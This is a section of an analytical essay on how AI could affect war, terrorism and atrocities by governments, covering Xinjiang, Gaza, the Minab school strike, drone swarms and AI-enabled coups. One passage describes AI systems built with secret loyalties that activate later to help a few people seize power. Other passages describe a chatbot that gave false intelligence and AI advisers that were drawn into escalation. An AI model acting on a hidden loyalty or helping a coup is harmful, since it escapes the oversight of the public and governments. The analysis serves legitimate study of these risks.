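There is a little survey evidence on whether using robots would make the public more willing to support war. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation at RAND's graduate school, found that the use of robots had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Moral arguments had the most influence. This counts against the fear that robots would increase public support for war, but a survey of citizens shows little about a ruler who does not need their approval. Infobae raises the concern that some politicians might think a war was worth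 the risk if they expected to lose only machines.

Accidents seem less likely to cause war than one might expect. Mueller cites strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, because leaders still have to choose to fight after a mishap. He sets aside the possibility that AI takes control of weapons on a large scale and starts a war on its own, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term.

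The risk of bad advice is harder to dismiss, because it misleads the people who are supposed to prevent a mistake from becoming a war. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* describes a CNN investigation, which reported that in spring 2026 a chatbot wrongly told a US analyst that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an official discovered the error. Human oversight worked, as Burdette and colleagues would expect, but only after aircraft had taken off.

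There is little systematic evidence on these questions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticises people who say AI will destabilise deterrence for relying on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative war games instead of testing their claims. The same criticism could be made of the reassuring view, since nobody has observed a crisis between nuclear powers that both had transformative AI. Its advantage is that deterrence and crisis management have a long record. Its conclusion also covers only *major* wars that AI *directly* triggers. AI might still worsen a dispute that began for other reasons, or contribute to smaller wars.

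### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps thinks uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. If those states cannot tell whether a new capability is for defence or attack, they assume the worst and arm themselves. Kreps cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

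AI could make this uncertainty worse because outsiders find it hard to assess. Kreps expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long time for misjudgement, so she would prefer development to move quickly and in view of other governments. She thinks that once AGI arrived, rivals could use it to simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions, and might avoid a crisis if their forecasts agreed. Governments and companies could keep their own systems for this and agree on common methods for testing them.

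Kreps's argument assumes "a moderate level of transparency". Governments must be able to follow a rival's progress through signs such as published test results and the scale of its computing, though they need not see its code. Kreps admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress and its rival does not. She hopes that moving in small, verifiable steps would limit this problem.

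This assumption looks doubtful in 2026. Companies develop the leading systems, and they can use a model internally without publishing its test results or even announcing that it exists. The results they do publish are harder to interpret than they used to be. Pruet and colleagues explain that modern models can solve many problems when they have enough computing power to reason for longer, but fail with less. A rival that sees a weak result cannot be sure whether the model is weak or was tested with too little computing power. Kreps welcomes the Trump administration's support for open models, but that support does not oblige companies to reveal their best ones.

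Even complete transparency might not make a fast race safe. It would reduce private information, one of Fearon's explanations for war, but it could make the commitment problem worse, because a government that saw its rival pulling ahead would know how little time it had left to act. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* raises the same objection, that learning more about a rival's AI could increase the risk of war. Fearon also thinks it plausible that a shorter path to AGI would produce more panicked responses. Speed and openness would therefore help most if the truth was reassuring, for example if neither side was close to a decisive advantage.

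### Forecasts, monitoring and growth

AI may also have benefits that do not depend on who wins a race, but they would have to be large to offset even a modest chance of disaster. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers a case in which AI is equally likely to make nuclear war ten times less likely or ten times more likely. If the yearly risk today is 0.5 per cent, it would become either 0.05 or 5 per cent. The average is about 2.5 per cent, or about five times the present risk. Someone who is completely unsure whether AI will raise or lower the risk should therefore still be worried.

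Better forecasting is one of the more plausible benefits of AI. Pruet and colleagues report that AI has recently become about as accurate as experts at predicting world events. A government that could foresee how a rival would respond might avoid a fatal mistake. But Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably predict whether the United States and China will go to war in a given year, or whether such a war would turn nuclear. Too many small events affect the outcome, and there are no past cases of such a war to check the forecast against. AI that predicts ordinary world events well may not predict the rare ones that matter most here.

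Two AI advisers might not calm each other down either. *AI as Strategist* (2026) found in experiments that even models that recognised the risk of escalation could be drawn into exchanges that spiralled toward conflict. A shared forecast might also be impossible if each government suspected the other of lying to the system about what it would fight for.

AI could also help people make and keep agreements. *How AI Is Changing War and Peace* (Williams, 2026) lists ceasefire monitoring and scenario planning for negotiators among AI's uses, and Miles Brundage wants researchers to develop AI that helps verify agreements about AI itself. More speculative proposals include AI judges that both sides trust and lie detectors that show whether a leader means to honour a treaty. Monitoring would reduce uncertainty about what a rival is doing now. But a lie detector would not solve the commitment problem,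 because a leader might sincerely promise restraint and then change their mind, or lose office, once their country was stronger.

Some people hope that economic growth would bring peace, since richer countries would have less need to take things from others and more to lose in a war. But how much those losses deter a state depends on how large they are relative to the value of what is in dispute. Growth would not help if it raised both by the same proportion, as it could with a territory full of chip factories. Many disputes also concern borders, security or national identity, and greater wealth would not settle the disagreement between China and Taiwan over who should govern the island.

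## The view that small groups and smaller wars are the greater danger

Nuclear deterrence works on governments because they have cities to lose and cannot hide. A sect that wants the world to end has little to lose, and a lone attacker may hope to avoid being identified. For this reason, some people who doubt that AI would bring a great-power war still expect it to make mass killing more likely.

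In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that if AI let people everywhere design, build and release a deadly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He worries slightly less about governments, because they can deter one another and sign treaties, and they have to consider whether a disease would spread back to their own population. Hendrycks and colleagues, who also fear a race between states, think AI could let terrorists carry out attacks on a scale that only states could manage before.

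*Dark Speculation* (2025) sets out a version of this argument by Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk. Few people have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the desire to use one, but AI could give the skill to those who have the desire. Suppose that 80 people in the world would start a pandemic if they could, and that one person in 100,000 has the skill. If skill and malice are unrelated, the chance that any of the 80 has the skill is less than 0.1 per cent. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, the chance would be about 55 per cent, even though nobody had become more malicious.

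### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula for the danger from terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often people attempt an attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the harm done by a successful attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is one serious attempt at mass killing per decade and 1 per cent of attempts succeed. That gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 successes a year, or one every 1,000 years on average. If AI raised the attempt rate to five per decade and the success rate to 10 per cent, there would be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years. If each success killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would rise from 100 deaths a year to 5,000.

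Halving any one factor would reduce the average toll to 2,500 deaths a year, and halving all three would reduce it to 625. If there were half as many attempts, or the success rate were half as high, an attack that killed 100,000 people would come every 40 years instead of every 20. If attacks were half as severe, they would still come every 20 years but would kill 50,000 people each.

Even 5,000 deaths a year is far below the 244,600 that Uppsala University counted from organised violence in 2025. The claim that small groups are the greater danger therefore depends mostly on how many people a single attack could kill. One attack every 20 years that killed 10 million people would mean 500,000 expected deaths a year, about twice the 2025 total. Very few weapons that a small group might obtain could kill so many, which is why Fearon is particularly worried about infectious agents that spread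 by themselves.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates an attack's success rate by dividing the attack into stages and multiplying the chances of passing each one. With five stages and a 40 per cent chance at each, about 1 per cent of attempts succeed. If AI made one stage certain, the success rate would rise only to about 2.6 per cent. To reach 10 per cent, AI would have to raise the chance at every stage to about 63 per cent. Simple multiplication can understate the danger, because an attacker who fails at a stage may have another way through it. Two independent routes with a 40 per cent chance each would give a 64 per cent chance of passing that stage.

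### What limited past attackers

According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the Japanese sect had the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered. It had both intent and money. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on its weapons programmes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had taught that his followers would survive a coming apocalypse. After the sect failed badly in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, he decided to bring it about.

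Between 1990 and 1993 the sect repeatedly tried to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves did not get sick. Bleek thinks the most likely reason is that the sect never obtained a dangerous microbe. He thinks it would probably have failed at later stages even if it had.

A lack of skill was one of the later obstacles. The head of the programme had studied virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews that Richard Danzig and his co-authors conducted with former leaders of the sect. At the study's launch, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The sect was also badly organised. Its leaders lost interest in projects quickly,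 and in 1990 they dismantled their weapons facilities because three arrests over a land purchase made them think the police were about to raid them.

Its chemical programme partly succeeded. On 20 March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) reports that the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500. The sect had enough skill and material to kill, but not on the scale that Asahara wanted. It had also kept going through years of failure, and Bleek warns that a failed attack may be followed by a better one. An AI adviser might have corrected some of the sect's mistakes, but it could not have given members practical experience, and Asahara would have had to listen to it. Experiments that measure how much AI helps people with biology are better evidence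 here than the case of one unusual sect.

In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress, killing five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory acted alone, but he died before trial and some experts doubt the conclusion. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skill and materials to do it without an organisation. Very few people in his position have wanted to do such a thing. Some of the letters included instructions to take penicillin, so even he may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible.

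When Bleek was writing, these were the only two known non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax. Many terrorist groups have reasons not to try. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a group with close ties to local people depends on them for recruits, money and legitimacy, and might lose that support by killing indiscriminately. AI would not remove that restraint, but a lone attacker does not have it. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns, had recommended biological weapons in his manifesto, but there is no evidence that he obtained any. AI would add most to the danger from people like him, who have the intent but lack the skill.

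### How smaller wars could feed terrorism

Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars also increase the danger from terrorism. According to the Global Terrorism Index, which they cite, about nine in ten terrorist attacks and 98 per cent of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict. They examine three routes by which such wars, combined with better AI, could lead to catastrophic attacks.

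The most direct way wars spread new weapons is by teaching fighters what no manual can, such as how to use a weapon while an enemy is trying to stop them. The evidence that this has already happened is mixed. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but that rise came before cartel members reportedly went to Ukraine for drone training. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 operators to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, but the group had been making its own drones since 2019, and the help seems to have made only a modest difference.

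AI could also help attackers plan. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. Unlike a manual, an AI system can answer a plotter's questions, and the plotter does not have to reveal the plan to a human accomplice. Several attackers and plotters used AI in 2025, but there is little evidence that it made their attacks more effective.

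Finally, AI might help different groups work together. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied militias, and Kempkey and colleagues think AI could help others build one faster. They know of no case in which AI has enabled a kind of cooperation that was impossible before.

Their judgements of how likely each factor is to rise as AI advances are as follows:

| Route | Attempts | Success | Severity | Confidence |
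|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Planning with AI | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Cooperation between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

The terms come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 75 per cent and "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 per cent. The judgements cover only the direction of change, so a rise in the success rate from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent would confirm a judgement of "highly likely" even if it hardly changed the danger.

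Kempkey and colleagues conclude that more small wars would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. But they acknowledge that advances in AI are the main cause in the second and third routes, and that war only adds to the effect. The table is therefore stronger evidence that AI would increase the danger than that smaller wars would increase it.

### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

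Kempkey and colleagues also model how a smaller war could become a war between great powers. They multiply four quantities: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that creates pressure for them to fight each other directly, and how often attempts to calm the situation fail.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two such wars begin each year, great powers take opposite sides in 10 per cent of them, 10 per cent of those become dangerous, and diplomacy then fails 5 per cent of the time. The annual chance of a great-power war is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. If diplomacy's success rate fell from 95 to 90 per cent, the risk would double.

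Kempkey and colleagues think the danger of escalation was high throughout the Cold War, even though none of its dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They think the superpowers managed this danger, sometimes only just. Governments had hours to decide, could talk to each other and could restrain the local forces they supported. AI might weaken these protections, for example if a proxy's autonomous weapon attacked a great power's ship by mistake.

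Part of their evidence for high danger is weak. The 1,152 moderately serious false alarms they cite from American missile-warning systems between 1977 and 1984 have little to do with proxy wars. Proxies can also keep a conflict limited. Russia fought through local forces in eastern Ukraine for eight years, and its confrontation with NATO became much worse after it invaded openly in 2022.

On the other hand, the fact that no proxy war became a superpower war is less reassuring than it seems. If each had a 7 per cent chance of doing so, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that none of 40 proxy wars would. This record also leaves out Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other for nearly three years. China was not yet a great power or a nuclear one, but the war shows that a local conflict can bring large states into direct combat.

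A second model covers indirect effects. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises, and the chance that a crisis leads to war, by a number that represents the effect of smaller wars, where 1 means no effect and anything higher means great-power war becomes more likely. Smaller wars could raise the risk by damaging trust or by letting armies test new weapons. In Ukraine, for instance, a machine-vision system called Avengers identifies about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that smaller wars help military AI develop and spread, but they leave open whether this makes great-power war more likely, partly because the new weapons may favour defenders.

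Overall, they judge that smaller wars probably raise the risk of great-power war as AI advances, perhaps only slightly. They do not estimate the risk that great powers will go to war for other reasons, so their study gives reason to take smaller wars seriously but cannot show that these wars are the greater danger.

### War over somebody else's attack

A small group could also cause a war between states if the victim blamed the wrong attacker. The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can tell who was responsible. Karl Mueller notes in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that the source of a cyberattack or an act of sabotage may be much harder to identify than that of a large missile strike. A group might imitate a state to start a war, or a government might misread the evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that hard-to-trace attacks could cause escalation between great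 powers.

How a government interprets evidence about an attack depends on what it already suspects. American investigators might find evidence that is twice as likely if China carried out an attack as if someone else did. An official who previously saw a 10 per cent chance that China was responsible should then raise it to 18 per cent, while one who started at 50 per cent during a crisis over Taiwan should raise it to 67 per cent. A clue that might be harmless in a quiet year could therefore lead to war in a tense one. AI could also supply false clues. Kempkey and colleagues cite research which found that deepfakes (realistic but fabricated recordings) can create provocations, hide who is responsible and leave leaders less time to decide.

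AI might also make governments slower to blame each other. If only states can carry out a certain kind of attack, the victim will naturally suspect a state, but a rival government becomes a less obvious culprit once many groups can do it. The risk of a mistaken war may therefore be highest in the early years, when small groups can already carry out such attacks but officials still assume that only states can. Later, states might attack each other more freely because they can blame terrorists.

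Governments do not have to act on their first suspicions. The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters made them look like the work of Islamist terrorists, and some commentators blamed Iraq, but the United States did not retaliate against anyone for the letters. In 1914, Serbian officers helped the men who killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Austria-Hungary had no proof that Serbia's government had ordered the killing, but it went to war because many of its leaders already wanted to fight Serbia.

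## The view that AI would make atrocities by governments easier

A government that turns on its own people does not have to fear nuclear retaliation from them, and it already has police, records and prisons that no terrorist group can match. Its need for many people to carry out mass killing or persecution may be one restraint, because any of them can refuse, leak the plan or stall. If AI did their work, a leader could commit atrocities with far fewer willing helpers.

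### What governments have needed people for

The argument divides the work into four steps, each of which AI might take over:

1. Clerks, police and informers find out who belongs to the targeted group and where they live. Surveillance software could do this.
2. Propagandists persuade others to take part or look away. Language models could write the propaganda.
3. Officials and officers turn a leader's wishes into lists, schedules and orders. AI agents could do the planning.
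4. Guards and soldiers imprison or kill the victims. Autonomous weapons could replace some of them.

Population registers and radio helped earlier governments with the first two steps, but people still had to do the rest.

The number of people involved matters most for leaks, because a single leak may be enough to warn the victims. In 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, warned Danish politicians that the Nazis were about to round up Denmark's Jews. More than 7,000 people escaped to Sweden, and the Germans deported fewer than 500. As an invented example, suppose a plan requires 1,000 people and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.995^1,000, or less than 1 per cent. If the plan requires only 20 people, the chance is about 90 per cent.

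Refusal is less reliable because somebody else can often step in. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led his army into the city. Refusal works better when it spreads. In 1991 the reluctance of Soviet special forces to storm the Russian parliament helped end a coup.

Often, most people ordered to take part in a massacre do not refuse. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German reserve police battalion of about 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander ordered them to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, but offered to excuse those who did not feel up to it. About a dozen men accepted at once. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads eventually avoided shooting or stopped. The others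 killed about 1,500 people that day.

The Nazis also found a way to kill that needed fewer perpetrators, partly because shooting people at close range strained the killers. At the Treblinka extermination camp, a few dozen Germans and about a hundred guards murdered more than 800,000 people in gas chambers. They still depended on large numbers of police and railway workers to bring the victims there.

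Some governments already have enough people willing to kill for them. Iranian security forces fired assault rifles into crowds during recent protests, according to a UN investigation that accused Iran of crimes against humanity (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). AI would make the most difference to a leader who wanted to commit an atrocity but could not count on enough people to carry it out or keep it secret.

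### Finding people in Xinjiang

The best-documented use of software to pick out people for persecution is in Xinjiang, in western China. Since 2017 the authorities there have detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's app in 2019 and found that using too much electricity or avoiding the neighbours could mark someone as suspicious.

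According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to the camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

China denies persecuting anyone. It describes the camps as vocational training centres that prevented terrorism and says all the trainees have left. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

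The platform let the authorities in Xinjiang sort a whole population quickly, but much of this relied on simple rules rather than advanced AI. The software made persecution more thorough, while the state also employed more people to carry it out, hiring tens of thousands of new police and sending officials to stay in Uyghur homes. A more capable AI might monitor phone calls and make the home visits unnecessary, but that has not been the pattern so far.

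Similar tools have spread to Myanmar, whose government has a smaller budget. The Stimson Center reports that the authorities there used surveillance drones, phone-cracking tools and hacking software to track citizens, and that this contributed to systematic attacks on civilians.

### Spreading hatred in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in which it killed thousands and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had circulated on Facebook for years. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that as many as 700 people worked on a secret military operation that built up Facebook pages about pop stars and other popular subjects and then used them to spread propaganda.

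Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International went further in 2022, alleging that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted hateful posts because such posts kept users' attention. Myanmar's government has denied that it committed genocide.

In Myanmar, AI's role was limited to selecting which Facebook posts people saw. People wrote the posts, and soldiers did most of the killing under orders. Nobody has shown how many of the Rohingya who were killed would have survived if Facebook had ranked posts differently. Propaganda may have done more to maintain public support for the army than to get soldiers to shoot.

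A government that wanted to do the same today would need far fewer than 700 people. *Generative AI, Mass Atrocities, and Atrocity Prevention* (2025) warns that AI can produce persuasive fake content on a large scale. The Stimson Center is particularly worried about deepfakes, since a convincing video of an attack that never happened could help leaders mobilise supporters quickly. However, Myanmar's army had plenty of propaganda without such tools, so making propaganda easier to produce may not always lead to more violence.

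### Choosing targets in Gaza

In its war in Gaza, Israel used a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, to recommend buildings to bomb, and another called Lavender to assess whether people were militants. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed anonymous intelligence officers for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. In 2024 six officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man. They also said that early in the war the army had accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

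If these numbers are right, the saving in labour was enormous. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. At one hour each, approving them would take about 20 years. A 10 per cent error rate across the whole list would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly marked to be killed.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. The 20-second checks and the error rate therefore remain allegations by anonymous officers, although several gave similar accounts.

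Common Dreams (2026), an American advocacy outlet, argues that such systems multiply harm to civilians, and quotes an Israeli intelligence source who called the result a "mass assassination factory". But it also blames very heavy bombs and a policy that let relatively junior officers order strikes. Its main example is an October 2023 air strike on the Jabalia refugee camp that targeted a single senior Hamas commander and killed at least 126 people, 68 of them children. AI may have helped to find the commander, but people chose the bombs and decided how many deaths were acceptable.

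More targets and looser rules on civilian deaths each magnified the other's effect. Doubling the number of targets from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of civilian deaths the army will accept by 5,000 if it allows five per strike, and by 15,000 if it allows 15. AI could therefore have contributed to a very high death toll by adding targets, even though it did not set the rules. A UN commission concluded in 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding that Israel rejects and that does not depend on which software the army used.

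### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Many people blamed AI. The most detailed account of its role is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), based on interviews with officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon investigation.

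The US military selected targets with the help of Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base, and American records still listed the site as military. Staff entered it into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those Maven recommended for the first day.

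The mistake predated the software's involvement. An analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Former military officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) therefore blamed the people who compiled the target lists. Albergotti adds that AI might have prevented the strike, since a closer look at satellite images or even an internet search would have revealed the school.

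Still, AI may have made the mistake harder to catch. Preparing target lists used to take hours, and Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that checks the intelligence on each target for inconsistencies.

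The Pentagon also had few people left who might have noticed the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and the team at the command that ran the war had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, though the officials were not sure that a review would have saved the school.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that no reporting has established that AI alone decided to attack the school. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says humans always make the final decision. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made it in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but the Pentagon had still not published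 its findings.

Minab is weak evidence that AI helps leaders who want to massacre civilians, because nobody has shown that the United States meant to kill children. It is better evidence for the related worry that AI replaces people who might have noticed an honest mistake, as well as refused a criminal order.

In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed "horror" at reports that fully autonomous Russian drones, which need no human approval to kill, had killed three people in Ukraine in August. Reuters had not verified the reports when it published *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026).

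### Who is guilty when software picks the victim

The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, so the law treats software as a tool. A leader who orders autonomous weapons to kill everyone in a village is as guilty as one who sends soldiers. Cases are more difficult when nobody wanted to kill civilians but somebody was careless.

UN investigators judged the Minab strike a war crime. They found that the school was the intended point of impact and that the United States had ordered the strike while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The US government rejects their findings.

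Recklessness of this kind may not be enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court. Article 30 of the Court's Rome Statute normally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. This is stricter than the standard at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which accepted recklessness for unlawful attacks on civilians. In any case, neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the Court.

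A known error rate might change who is most to blame. If one name in ten on a list is wrong, an officer who approves one name takes a 10 per cent risk of killing the wrong person. A commander who approves 100 names has about a 0.003 per cent chance (0.9^100) of making no mistakes, so he or she can be practically certain that an innocent person will die. A defence lawyer would reply that the law of war forgives honest mistakes if the attacker took feasible precautions.

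Commanders are also responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent. But this rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. Programmers are even harder to convict, because convicting someone of helping with a crime usually requires proof that their purpose was to make it easier. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls the result an accountability gap, since an operator may be unable to understand or predict what the machine will do. The gap mainly protects careless people, because someone who plans an atrocity is still guilty if they automate it, though there may be fewer accomplices to testify against them.

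Soldiers also have a legal duty to disobey some orders. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity is manifestly unlawful, so a soldier who obeys it cannot use the order as an excuse. That duty offers no protection if AI systems carry out the order instead of soldiers.

### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Autonomous weapons would carry out the last step, the killing. Campaigners against them argue that a large swarm of small armed drones would be a weapon of mass destruction and might be easier to get than a nuclear bomb. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated that killing 100,000 people with such a swarm would cost $40 million. He assumes that each drone costs $100 and that half of them succeed, so the attack would take 200,000 drones, or $20 million, which he doubles to pay for delivery.

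Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, doubt that swarms could soon kill a million people, their threshold for a global catastrophe. They list several barriers:

- A swarm may cost more for the same effect than weapons that states already have. For comparison, estimates for one North Korean nuclear warhead range from $18 million to $53 million.
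- Factories may not be able to make enough drones. A 2019 forecast expected armed forces to buy only 2,000 attack drones in the following decade, although people bought about five million consumer drones in 2020 alone.
- Very small drones have too little power, range and payload to do much more than reconnaissance.
- Larger drones could each kill many people, but the attacker would then need much more ammunition.
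- Somebody has to get the swarm to its victims, which the estimates of cost mostly ignore.

The war in Ukraine has weakened the point about factories. Ukraine alone now makes millions of small drones a year, though people pilot most of them. At Aguirre's success rate, killing a million people would take two million drones. The other barriers remain. A government that wanted to kill a million foreigners quickly could also use nuclear weapons, if it had them.

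A mass atrocity requires far fewer deaths than a global catastrophe. A drone swarm that killed 100,000 civilians would kill more than all the one-sided violence that Rustad counted in 2025. A government using drones inside its own country would not have to get them past foreign defences, and it could hardly use nuclear weapons there without ruining its own territory. Drones could also target people who match a profile and spare everybody else. Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide as uses that researchers have neglected, so their doubts about a global catastrophe offer little reassurance about atrocities by governments.

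### Taking power without an army's consent

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to the seizure of power. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who obey. If AI could do their jobs, a few people might take over a country without persuading anyone else to help.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that person. Someone who builds such systems could give them a secret loyalty that would show only after the army depended on them. Or a small group, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

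People who seized power in a coup might rule without much bloodshed, but they would need very little from the population if machines did the fighting and much of the work. They would have less reason to fear mutinies and strikes, and that fear helps protect people from atrocities. Automation adopted for ordinary reasons could remove this protection even without a coup.

James Fearon's point about slow adoption applies here too, because a secret loyalty is useless until armies have handed over a lot of power to AI, and officers who value their own positions have good reason to resist that transfer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments and companies to use the delay to inspect systems for secret loyalties, give several groups access to the most powerful AI, and forbid AI systems from helping with a coup.

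### Seeing an atrocity coming

If atrocities needed fewer people, they might also be harder to foresee. The UN's framework for spotting atrocity risks judges a government's capacity by factors such as personnel, weapons, training and money, but the Stimson Center's review found that the framework leaves out the ability to track and target victims. A government could therefore buy a system like the one in Xinjiang without appearing more capable of an atrocity under the framework.

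The review recommends watching for investment in surveillance technology but warns against treating every purchase as a threat, since many states use such technology lawfully. Whether the law restrains a system's operators may be a better guide to the risk of atrocities than the system itself. According to the review, technology is unlikely to change the basic motives for atrocities, such as ideology and grievance, although it could create new inequalities for people to resent.

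AI could also help prevent atrocities. It could search social media for dehumanising language, which may come before mass violence, and help write messages that counter it. Investigators have used satellite images to track perpetrators in countries including South Sudan, the Central African Republic and Myanmar. Automated persecution also leaves records, and much of what the world knows about Xinjiang comes from leaked files.

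Better warnings do not necessarily bring help, however, because somebody must also be able and willing to act on them. Researchers at Yale University used satellite images to warn for more than a year about the danger to El Fasher in Sudan, but massacres happened there anyway.

### More precise weapons and machines that refuse

Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues that the choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones, and that dumb ones are scarier. AI could help an army spare civilians if it wants to. An unnamed source told the Los Angeles Times that the feature Palantir added to Maven after Minab has already caught some anomalies. But precision would also help a government that wanted to kill a particular minority without hitting anyone else.

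A more direct answer is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders. In some ways it might be better at refusing than the men Browning studied, since it would feel no pressure from comrades and have no career to worry about. If every copy refused, a leader could not simply pass the job to another, as leaders can with human officers.

Relying on AI systems to refuse to take part in atrocities has two serious problems. First, a system may see only a harmless-looking part of the work, such as matching a list of names to a list of addresses, much as a railway clerk might see only a timetable. Second, the government may control the system, and could retrain it to obey or use a different one. A single change to the software could remove every copy's objections at once, whereas a government using human soldiers would have to overcome the consciences of thousands of people.

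### Company limits on what governments may do

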